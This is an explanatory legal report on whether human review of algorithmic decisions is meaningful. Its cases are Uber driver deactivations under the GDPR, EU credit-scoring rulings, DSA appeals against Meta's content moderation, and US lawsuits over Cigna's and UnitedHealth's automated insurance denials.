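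The accusations began with software that applied dozens of rules to drivers' data. One rule, which Uber later explained, compared the number of rides for which a driver had collected a cancellation fee with the number he had completed in the same period. One driver had collected the fee unusually often in a short time, so the software flagged possible fraud. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, such as passengers repeatedly failing to turn up at a crowded station.

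Uber denied that the software made the final decision. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber argued that a specialist team investigated each signal using internal protocols and its own experience, and could close an account only if two employees agreed. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim under Article 22.

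### Why the appeal court found the checks insufficient

The Court of Appeal heard much the same description but wanted evidence that it applied to these drivers. Uber's team worked in Kraków and had not spoken to three of them. In the judgment, as quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), the court found that Uber had not shown the staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications or knowledge, or how they had influenced the decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, notes that Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

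The requirement that two employees agree did not help Uber. If neither of them investigates, a second approval adds nothing.

The court's approach to evidence matters more to other people subject to AI decisions than its view of Uber's team does. The court expected Uber to show that the checks were real, so Uber's failure to produce records counted against it. This partly removes the problem of proof that the woman in the invented benefits case would face in a negligence claim.

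The fourth driver lost. Uber stated that it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court considered the interview plausible evidence of human intervention, so he could not use Article 22 to challenge the fraud finding, even though it did not prove that he had committed fraud.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues instead classify human involvement by the structure of the process. They call it trivial monitoring when a person can only accept an output or stop the process, and they criticise Article 22 for taking too little account of such differences. The Amsterdam test suits account closures better, because a reviewer can answer the yes-or-no question of whether to close an account either after a careful investigation or without investigating at all.

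### What the court ordered

Uber had to give the three successful drivers access to the personal data behind the closures, so that they could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their data, it also had to provide meaningful information about the automated decisions. The court's standard was that this information should cover the factors the system considered and their relative weight, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons.

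Uber replied that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. The court accepted that a company may sometimes withhold information, but considered a complete refusal disproportionate.

The court decided two related cases on the same day. In one, drivers in the UK asked how Uber allocated and priced rides. The court held that pricing affected them significantly, because many small decisions together determined their income. In the other, Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had to explain its use of drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe the 2021 first-instance ruling in the Ola case as the first Dutch recognition of a right to have the logic of a fully automated decision explained.

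Metikoš calls the judgments a partial victory. The court limited the right to this information to solely automated decisions. Metikoš thinks the wording of Article 15 allows a broader reading, which the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020. On the narrow reading, a company can avoid explaining an influential algorithm by showing that a person really made the final decision. The AI Act's right to an explanation could fill part of that gap.

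The orders these drivers won did not put them back to work, but another group obtained a reinstatement order in Amsterdam in April 2021. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court told Uber to reactivate accounts within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs. Uber had not defended the case, so the court issued a default judgment without testing any evidence about human review. The judgment shows that a court can reverse an account closure under Article 22, but gives little guidance on when it will do so in a contested case.

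### The penalties for not explaining

On 5 October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not fully complied with the appeal court's order, because it had still not given two of the drivers a sufficient explanation. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Uber had supplied more information about a human review that the appeal court had already found inadequate, and had argued again that the decisions were not automated, but had disclosed nothing meaningful about the software's role. The driver flagged over cancellation fees, by contrast, had received enough information for the time being.

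The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. The judge refused to cap the penalty and suggested that Uber might be deliberately protecting its business model. Under Dutch law, the money goes to the successful claimants.

This was a large sum for two drivers who had lost access to an app, but it was a penalty for disobeying a court order. If Uber had explained the closures on time, the drivers would have received none of it, no matter how poor the original review was.

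### A fine for automated suspensions

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty on Uber in a separate case, fining it €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about those decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

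The authority found that Uber's systems had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". This is a simpler breach than the one in the Amsterdam appeal, where employees had at least formally approved the closures.

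Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies the finding that it ever automated permanent closures. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final decision by October 2026.

Drivers do not receive any of the fine, and those who want compensation have to bring a separate claim. Their complaint may have changed Uber's conduct, since the regulator found that the violations had stopped.

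### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

The Amsterdam judges had to decide whether Uber's own employees had played a real part in the decisions. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice considered a process split between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

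In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender would usually not know how it was calculated.

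This ruling could help the man in the hypothetical German loan case. The facts differ because his bank ran the scoring software itself. But by the same reasoning, a decision may not count as human just because a loan officer signed it, if she almost always follows the score. If the bank's logs recorded 400 ten-second refusals in a row, a court could reasonably treat them as solely automated.

A high rate of agreement is weaker evidence without those ten seconds. If the software is right in 98 of 100 cases, even a perfect overseer will agree with it 98 times. An officer who overlooked one mismatched address but read the rest of the file would have made a careless check rather than a symbolic one, and Article 22 does not prohibit carelessness.

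### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

To contest a score, a person needs to know what produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet made the assessment but would not explain it properly. An Austrian court held that the company owed her more information, and the dispute later reached the Court of Justice.

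In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The company might instead explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. An Uber driver, for example, might learn that the software would not have flagged him if he had collected five cancellation fees instead of twelve.

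The court linked this right to the safeguards in Article 22, because people cannot effectively state their views or contest a decision they do not understand. It also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically bar disclosure because a trade secret is involved.

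This solution is clearer than the one the Amsterdam court had in 2023. A driver still has to bring the dispute before an authority or a judge, which took the phone customer years over a contract worth €10 a month.

### Human review under the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) extends the right to human review to cases like the fourth Uber driver's. It covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a worker can request a review even if a person made the final decision. This right applies to self-employed workers as well as employees.

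Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to oversee their automated systems and evaluate the effects at least every two years. They must have enough staff to do this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Unlike the GDPR, the directive makes no exception to this rule for contracts or consent.

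The directive also bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating overseers for doing their job. This addresses one of the bad incentives that Laux identified. An Uber employee in Kraków, for example, might hesitate to reopen accounts if managers regarded every reversal as a loss to the fraud team. The protection helps overseers who want to intervene, but it does little about those who approve everything, because the directive places its duties on the platform and creates no personal liability for overseers.

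Under Article 11, a platform that closes a worker's account must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect and let the worker discuss the decision with a designated contact person. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

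The review remains internal, and the platform could assign it to a colleague of the person who made the mistake. The directive does not specify how thoroughly a person must consider an account closure, so courts will probably still need something like the Amsterdam test. But a worker who receives reasons on the first day and a reply within two weeks of asking for a review is much better off than the Uber drivers, who waited years for an explanation.

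Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a worker cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company and has to use the GDPR until the national law is ready. The directive covers only work performed in the EU, so it would not cover three of the four Amsterdam claimants.

### Damages for a sham review

None of these review rights guarantees that a driver recovers lost earnings. The main route to recovering them is Article 82 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-financial harm caused by an infringement of the regulation.

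Suppose a driver in Lisbon earns €500 a week after costs through an app. Software flags his detours as fraud, and two employees approve the closure of his account without opening the file. It takes him twelve weeks to get the account back, during which he earns €200 a week delivering food. His financial loss is €3,600.

The driver first has to prove an infringement, and the Amsterdam judgment makes this easier if the company has no records of a real check. He then has to prove a loss and show that the infringement caused it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, which had estimated people's political preferences, the Court of Justice held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to damages. It also held that non-financial harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The driver could therefore also claim for distress if he can show that he suffered it.

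Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because the company can argue that a careful employee would have closed the account anyway. The driver has a good answer if road closures explain the detours, but if the evidence was ambiguous, he faces the same difficulty as a claimant in negligence.

The overseer's degree of fault does not affect the amount of damages. In another 2023 case, about a German medical service, the Court of Justice held that damages under Article 82 compensate rather than punish, so courts need not consider how serious the fault was. For the same infringement and loss, the driver receives €3,600 whether the employees deliberately ignored his file or misunderstood their instructions.

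Collective claims could make such sums worth pursuing. In 2026, a foundation linked to the drivers' campaign sued Uber in the Netherlands on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without human involvement, contrary to Article 22. Economists working for the foundation provisionally estimated that 48 per cent of drivers in their Dutch data had lost hourly income, by an average of €7,508 a year. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Even if the claim succeeds, it will not settle how to compensate a driver for a sham review, because the foundation alleges that nobody reviewed these decisions at all.

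The foundation is suing two Uber companies and no employees. Article 82 of the GDPR allows claims only against a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf. An employee who follows the company's procedures is neither. If Uber had outsourced the checks, the contractor could be liable as a processor, but only for breaching the GDPR's rules for processors or departing from Uber's lawful instructions.

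That leaves national law for any claim against the reviewers themselves. For staff employed in Kraków, the natural starting point would be the Polish Labour Code, under which only the employer has to compensate outsiders for harm that an employee causes while doing the job. The employer can then recover up to three months' pay from the employee, or more if the employee caused the harm intentionally.

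## Appeals against content moderation at Meta and under EU law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lets users of online platforms challenge decisions to remove their posts or suspend their accounts. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A successful appeal restores a post or an account, but other people's posts can still be removed because of the same error if it isn't corrected.

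### From internal review to the courts

In 2025, Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, although the picture followed parent company Meta's rule on blurring nipples. The photographer could ask Meta for another review. If Meta upheld the removal, the next step within its own system was an appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation. The Board chooses which appeals to hear and takes very few.

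Users in the EU can also go to an independent dispute body, without first completing Meta's internal review, or to a court. The photographer went to one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the body disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

Meta could have refused, because the decisions of such bodies do not bind platforms. The Oversight Board's decisions on particular posts bind Meta only because Meta agreed to this in the Board's charter. The Board's wider recommendations are not binding, although Meta must respond to them. Only a court can issue a ruling that Meta is legally required to obey.

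### Reasons, complaints and outside bodies under the DSA

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account. The statement must set out the facts, the law or platform rule that the user allegedly broke, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether the platform used automation to find the content or decide what to do with it. The Uber drivers had to sue for much of this kind of information. But the statement does not have to include details that a liability claim would need, such as the moderator's name or how long the moderator spent on the post.

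Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must handle complaints diligently, give reasons for the outcome and reverse unjustified decisions without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. This protection is broader than the GDPR's right to human intervention because it applies even if a person made the first decision.

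The article does not specify how closely a person must look at each complaint. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the median complaint about Facebook or Instagram took 0.9 hours to resolve in the first half of 2025. Facebook alone received more than 12,000 complaints a day about removed content in the EU. A quick answer helps the user, but these figures do not show whether the review was more than the "purely symbolic act" that the Amsterdam court found at Uber.

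The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions do not comply with the DSA (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). If it confirms the finding, it can fine Meta.

Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and it cannot impose a binding settlement. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses does not have to pay the platform's costs unless they acted in obvious bad faith.

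### The Colombian police cartoon

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a human mistake that software repeated many times. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers kicking and beating someone on the ground. Meta removed the cartoon 16 months later, in January 2022.

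The removal resulted from a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that Meta has already judged. Meta converts each image into a string of data called a hash, and software looks for posts that match it. Depending on the bank's settings, the software can delete a matching post, add a warning to it or ignore it, and can search old posts as well as new ones. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, so the software deleted identical copies.

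That reviewer was in effect a first-degree overseer of every later removal but did not see any of the posts. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this type of bank. The Board did not explain in its decision how the cartoon passed that check.

Meta first removed the image under its policy on dangerous organisations. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under its policy on violence and incitement instead. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Of the 215 users who appealed removals of the same image, 210 won, and the user in this case was presumably one of the five who lost.

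The 210 successful appeals did not remove the image from the bank because each one decided only whether to restore a particular post. The software could therefore keep deleting copies. The same problem arose on a larger scale in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where an agency did not act on tribunal rulings against it.

Meta had a system for detecting this kind of error. The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers around the time Meta removed the user's post, but a month later Meta had still not reviewed the image. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had passed the alert on to the people responsible for judging content, and Meta did not say when it would have dealt with it.

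Meta corrected the error only after the Board selected the case. It restored the user's post about a month after removing it, then reversed all the remaining removals and the related account penalties, which helped people who had never appealed. Meta would not let the Board publish the total number of removals, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system.

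The post was already back when the Board formally overturned its removal in September 2022, but the Board's recommendations could still help other users. It asked Meta to reassess banked images with high rates of successful appeal, limit the time it takes to remove wrongly banked images, and publish error rates for each policy. In its 2025 report on Facebook, Meta says it monitors appeals and reviews an entry in its matching lists again if the figures look abnormal, but it gives no threshold or deadline.

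Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 and had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of them. This figure combines two kinds of commitment, and a promise to explore a recommendation is much weaker than a promise to carry it out.

### How often appeals succeed

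Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, which records the original decisions but not the outcomes of appeals. Figures on those outcomes come from the Commission, the platforms and the dispute bodies.

| Decisions appealed | Appeals decided or received | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All platforms, internal appeals in the DSA's first two years | 165 million | 30% |
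| Content that Facebook removed in the EU, January to June 2025 | 2,253,559 | 35% |
| Accounts that Facebook closed in the EU, same period | 3,802,328 | 23% |
| Content that Facebook left up after a report, same period | 1,942,363 | 10% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, cases where it saw the content, April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

Restoration rates varied widely between policies. Facebook restored content after 94 per cent of complaints about removals under its cybersecurity policy, but after only 12 per cent of complaints about removals for hateful conduct.

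Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year covered by its report and could consider about half of them. It made over 10,200 decisions. In 7,378 of these decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default without judging the case.

Most of these defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but obtained the content it needed in fewer than 150. Unlike the Amsterdam court in the Uber case, the centre cannot penalise a platform that ignores its decision, so the user may remain locked out. Meta's own Oversight Board did not decide a case on a permanently disabled account until 2026, when it upheld the ban and called for a fair appeals process.

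A party that wins on the merits may still not see the platform carry out the decision. Facebook received 491 decisions from out-of-court bodies in the first half of 2025, of which 295 went against it, and reported implementing the decisions in 32 per cent of disputes. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 disputes over content left online, and Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of decisions in those disputes that platforms had carried out.

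The centre started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. RTÉ (2025) reported that it would later rely on fees that platforms pay for each case. This keeps the service free for users but gives the centre a financial reason to attract more disputes.

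### Reversal rates and error rates

A reversal rate of 35 per cent does not mean that 35 per cent of all removals were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone who believes the platform made a mistake has more reason to complain than someone who knowingly posted spam. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, complaints equalled about 4 per cent of removals for spam and 23 per cent of those for bullying and harassment.

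Meta estimates its error rate by taking samples of the content it has removed and having people label each removal as correct or incorrect. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines "precision" as the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram worldwide at the end of the first half of 2026. On that measure, roughly 9 per cent of Facebook's removals and 8 per cent of Instagram's were wrong.

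An invented example with similar proportions shows how the two rates can differ. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. Of the 100 users who appeal, 40 are right that their post broke no rule. Reviewers restore 35 of those 40 posts and reject the other appeals.

- The reversal rate is 35 per cent, because 35 of the 100 appeals succeed.
- The error rate is 9 per cent, because 90 of the 1,000 removals were wrong.
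- The platform reverses only 3.5 per cent of all its removals, and 55 innocent posts stay down. The authors of 50 of them never appealed.

The reversal rate can also be lower than the error rate. If careless reviewers restored only 5 of the 40 posts, the reversal rate would be 5 per cent. A platform could therefore appear more accurate because its appeal reviews had become worse.

Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. It is similar to the 3.5 per cent in the example, and it excludes errors that nobody corrects. Meta calls the rate only an approximate guide to accuracy.

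Precision is a better measure of wrongful removals, but it depends on Meta's reading of its own rules, and the people who label the samples make mistakes. It does not yet cover every type of enforcement, and it cannot measure how much harmful content Meta failed to remove.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured as a share of removals or of all content posted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals was wrong, but that Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content posted. The first figure is more relevant to someone whose post was removed.

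### What happens to moderators and managers

None of these appeals can establish that a moderator or manager was personally at fault. Appeals Centre Europe decides whether the platform followed its own policies. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions, and in the cartoon case it did not blame the reviewer who banked the image or the engineers who received the alert. It suggested that Meta consider adding reviewers and giving them more training and time.

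Meta audits random samples of reviewers' decisions and keeps testing reviewers after their initial training. Its 2025 report on Facebook describes no penalty for moderators whose decisions the company reverses, or for their managers. An employer might still discipline a moderator for repeated errors, but the user would not normally learn about it.

Meta's moderators often work for contractors. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 workers in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a union is suing both companies to have the redundancies cancelled. The dispute is about the workers' rights, not the accuracy of their moderation decisions.

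Meta is also replacing reviewers with AI. Social Media Today reported that the number of Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the company's next report. People still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from Meta employees that users now find it harder to get wrongful removals corrected. Meta responds that its newer systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people. Both claims could be true, since a system can make fewer mistakes and still leave users with nobody to correct the ones it makes.

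These appeals do not provide compensation, but Article 54 of the DSA allows users to claim it from a platform for losses caused by a breach of its duties under the Act. A mistaken removal is not automatically a breach. If the Czech photographer had lost sales while the picture was down, they might argue that Meta had not handled a complaint diligently and that a proper review would have restored the picture sooner. Article 54 gives no claim against the individual moderator. To sue that person, a user would first have to find out who it was and would need a basis in national law.

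## Doctors who sign off algorithmic insurance denials in the United States

Health insurers in the United States can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but various laws and insurance policies require a doctor to make or confirm that decision. Two proposed class actions allege that Cigna and UnitedHealth left the decision to software. Both companies deny this, and neither case had reached trial by late 2026. The patients have not named any reviewing doctor as a defendant.

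### How an insurer denies a claim

A hospital or doctor's office sends the insurer codes for the patient's diagnosis and treatment. For expensive care, the insurer often decides in advance whether to pay (prior authorisation), and it can also stop paying during a long stay in a nursing facility. It usually decides whether to pay for routine tests after they are done.

Refusing a claim for lack of medical necessity is a clinical judgement, and insurers employ doctors, known as medical directors, to make it. An insurer does not need a doctor to reject a claim with a missing code. Before a medical director decides, software may compare the claim's codes with a list or predict how much care the patient will need. A medical director who can overrule the software's result is a first-degree overseer. Patients can appeal a refusal, usually to the insurer first and then to an outside reviewer.

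The legal requirement for a doctor depends on the type of insurance:

- Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under federal rules, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a medical denial before the plan issues it. The plan must consider the patient's own history, the doctors' recommendations and the clinical notes.
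- Most plans that private employers provide come under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits. Its rules require the plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals against a medical denial, but not for the first decision. The plan's own terms may go further.
- States can set rules for the insurers they regulate. California allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request on medical grounds.

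### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx stands for "procedure-to-diagnosis", according to Courthouse News. The system checks whether Cigna accepts a treatment for the patient's diagnosis. For example, if a doctor orders a vitamin test for tiredness, and tiredness is not on the list of accepted diagnoses for that test, the system marks the claim for denial.

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica took the figures from documents. A doctor who signed off a batch of 500 denials in ten minutes would produce the same average, so it does not show that anyone looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds.

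Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They allege that its doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files.

Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how and when it used PxDx. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm." That dispute matters little for oversight, because a doctor can approve results without reading the files just as easily whether those results come from a simple list or an advanced AI model.

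### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The software in the other lawsuit, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes how the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients, then produces a target discharge date.

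One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then stopped because it considered further days medically unnecessary. He had been in physical therapy for about two and a half weeks, and his therapist had noted weakness and reduced movement. His family says that UnitedHealth rejected his first appeal around 1 August 2022 and that his appeals were still pending when he died in July 2023. The family says it paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care in the meantime.

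The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that would allow a difference of less than five hours. If the allegation is true, reviewers were formally allowed to disagree with the software but could have lost their jobs for doing so.

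UnitedHealth denies these allegations. In a 2023 statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), a spokesman described nH Predict as a guide that helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need. The company told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge cited a 2024 Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the patients' account, but it does not show whether software or doctors made the decisions, a question the judge left for later in the case.

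### The figures for appeals

The complaint alleges that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed, and it treats this as a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict. The lawyers make the claim "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it. Even if the figure is correct, it is not an error rate, because patients who appeal are not a random sample. The same problem applies to appeals against Meta's removals.

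A second figure comes from a senator's statement at a hearing that appeals reverse more than 80 per cent of prior authorisation denials. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) disputes that this figure is true of the company's own denials. It also objects that the 90 per cent figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

The complaint also states that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. That figure comes from a study by the health research organisation KFF of plans sold to individuals through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not of Medicare Advantage. According to KFF's separate figures for Medicare Advantage, patients appealed roughly one in ten prior authorisation denials in 2022 and 2023, about fifty times the share in the complaint.

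If both of the complaint's figures were right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980 denials again.

### The duty to appeal before suing

Medicare patients normally have to complete every stage of appeal before a court will hear their case. They first appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions, and can then ask it to reconsider its decision. The later stages are a hearing before an administrative law judge and a review by the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the patients suing UnitedHealth had completed every stage.

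Glennette Kell's experience shows why a patient might not appeal a denial. She had injured her knee and leg and could not walk when UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing care in September 2023. She won her appeal on 27 September, but by her account UnitedHealth had sent her another denial the day before. She lost the next appeal and paid about $10,000 for her care.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim excused the patients from completing their appeals. Some had suffered harm that a later payment could not repair. The appeals also appeared futile, because UnitedHealth allegedly issued a new denial after each successful appeal and paid the few patients who reached the last stages, so no case ever became ready for court. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true.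 UnitedHealth denies both practices.

Members of employer plans face a similar obstacle under ERISA, since courts generally expect them to use the plan's internal appeal before they sue. This lets an insurer correct its mistakes cheaply, but it works badly for someone who needs nursing care this week and cannot afford it during the appeal.

### Pre-emption under the Medicare Act

Judge Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims as pre-empted, meaning that federal law displaced the state law behind them. The Medicare Act's standards replace almost all state law about Medicare Advantage plans. The patients had relied on state laws, including those against unfair insurance practices. To decide those claims, the judge would have had to assess whether UnitedHealth's denials, or its way of making them, were reasonable, which federal rules already cover.

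The two remaining claims are for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care. The court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any patient needed more treatment. The judge later clarified that the patients can base their claims only on breaches of those documents.

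The law firm DLA Piper (2025) expects other plaintiffs to use the same argument against insurers whose use of AI conflicts with their contracts. But insurers can weaken the argument by changing the contract wording. If a new policy promises only that "clinical staff, assisted by software" will decide, patients will have much less to sue over.

In a suit over the nH Predict algorithm in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, the insurer Humana argued that the patients had not exhausted their appeals and that the Medicare Act pre-empted their claims. According to the press release *Federal Judge Acknowledges "Serious" Allegations and "Grave" Issues* (2025), a California court dismissed a separate case about UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans solely on pre-emption grounds, but acknowledged "grave issues" about access to care.

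### The UnitedHealth case in late 2026

The surviving contract claims have given the patients access to evidence they could not get through an appeal. Kell alleges that after each denial she asked which doctor had made the decision and that UnitedHealth refused to tell her. During the lawsuit, the company identified the medical directors who had reviewed the named patients' claims. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered it to provide more names, along with documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about care. UnitedHealth must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, but it does not have to hand over the source code.

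These records could show whether the medical directors were free to disagree with the software. The woman in the invented benefits case would need evidence of this kind. The patients obtained the order more than two years after they sued.

The plaintiffs now also face a dispute about damages. One of their methods would compensate everyone in the group for overpaying for insurance, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). In *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked to add the defence that a court should not recalculate its rates because regulators had approved them. The magistrate judge allowed this in September without deciding whether the defence is correct.

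*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the case as a class action and set 6 December 2027 as the trial-ready date. Those dates may change, because the court has extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked the parties to propose a new schedule (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

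Plaintiffs Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull died after their lawyers filed the amended complaint in April 2024. By September 2026, their estates or executors had replaced them in the case.

### Pre-emption under ERISA

ERISA limits both where people with employer plans can sue and what they can recover. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), a Texas man's insurer refused to pay for the painkiller his doctor had prescribed. He took a cheaper one and suffered severe internal bleeding. The Supreme Court held that ERISA barred his claim under a Texas law that made insurers liable for careless treatment decisions. He could have sued for the cost of the drug or for an order to cover it, but not for his injuries.

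The patients in the Cigna case therefore relied mainly on ERISA itself. They asked for the benefits that Cigna had denied, and alleged that it had breached its duty to run their plans according to the plans' terms. They added a claim under California's law against unfair competition. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) decided which of these could continue:

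- Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because none of the six patients had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.
- He allowed three patients to continue with the claim that Cigna had broken the plans' terms. The other three could not, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims.
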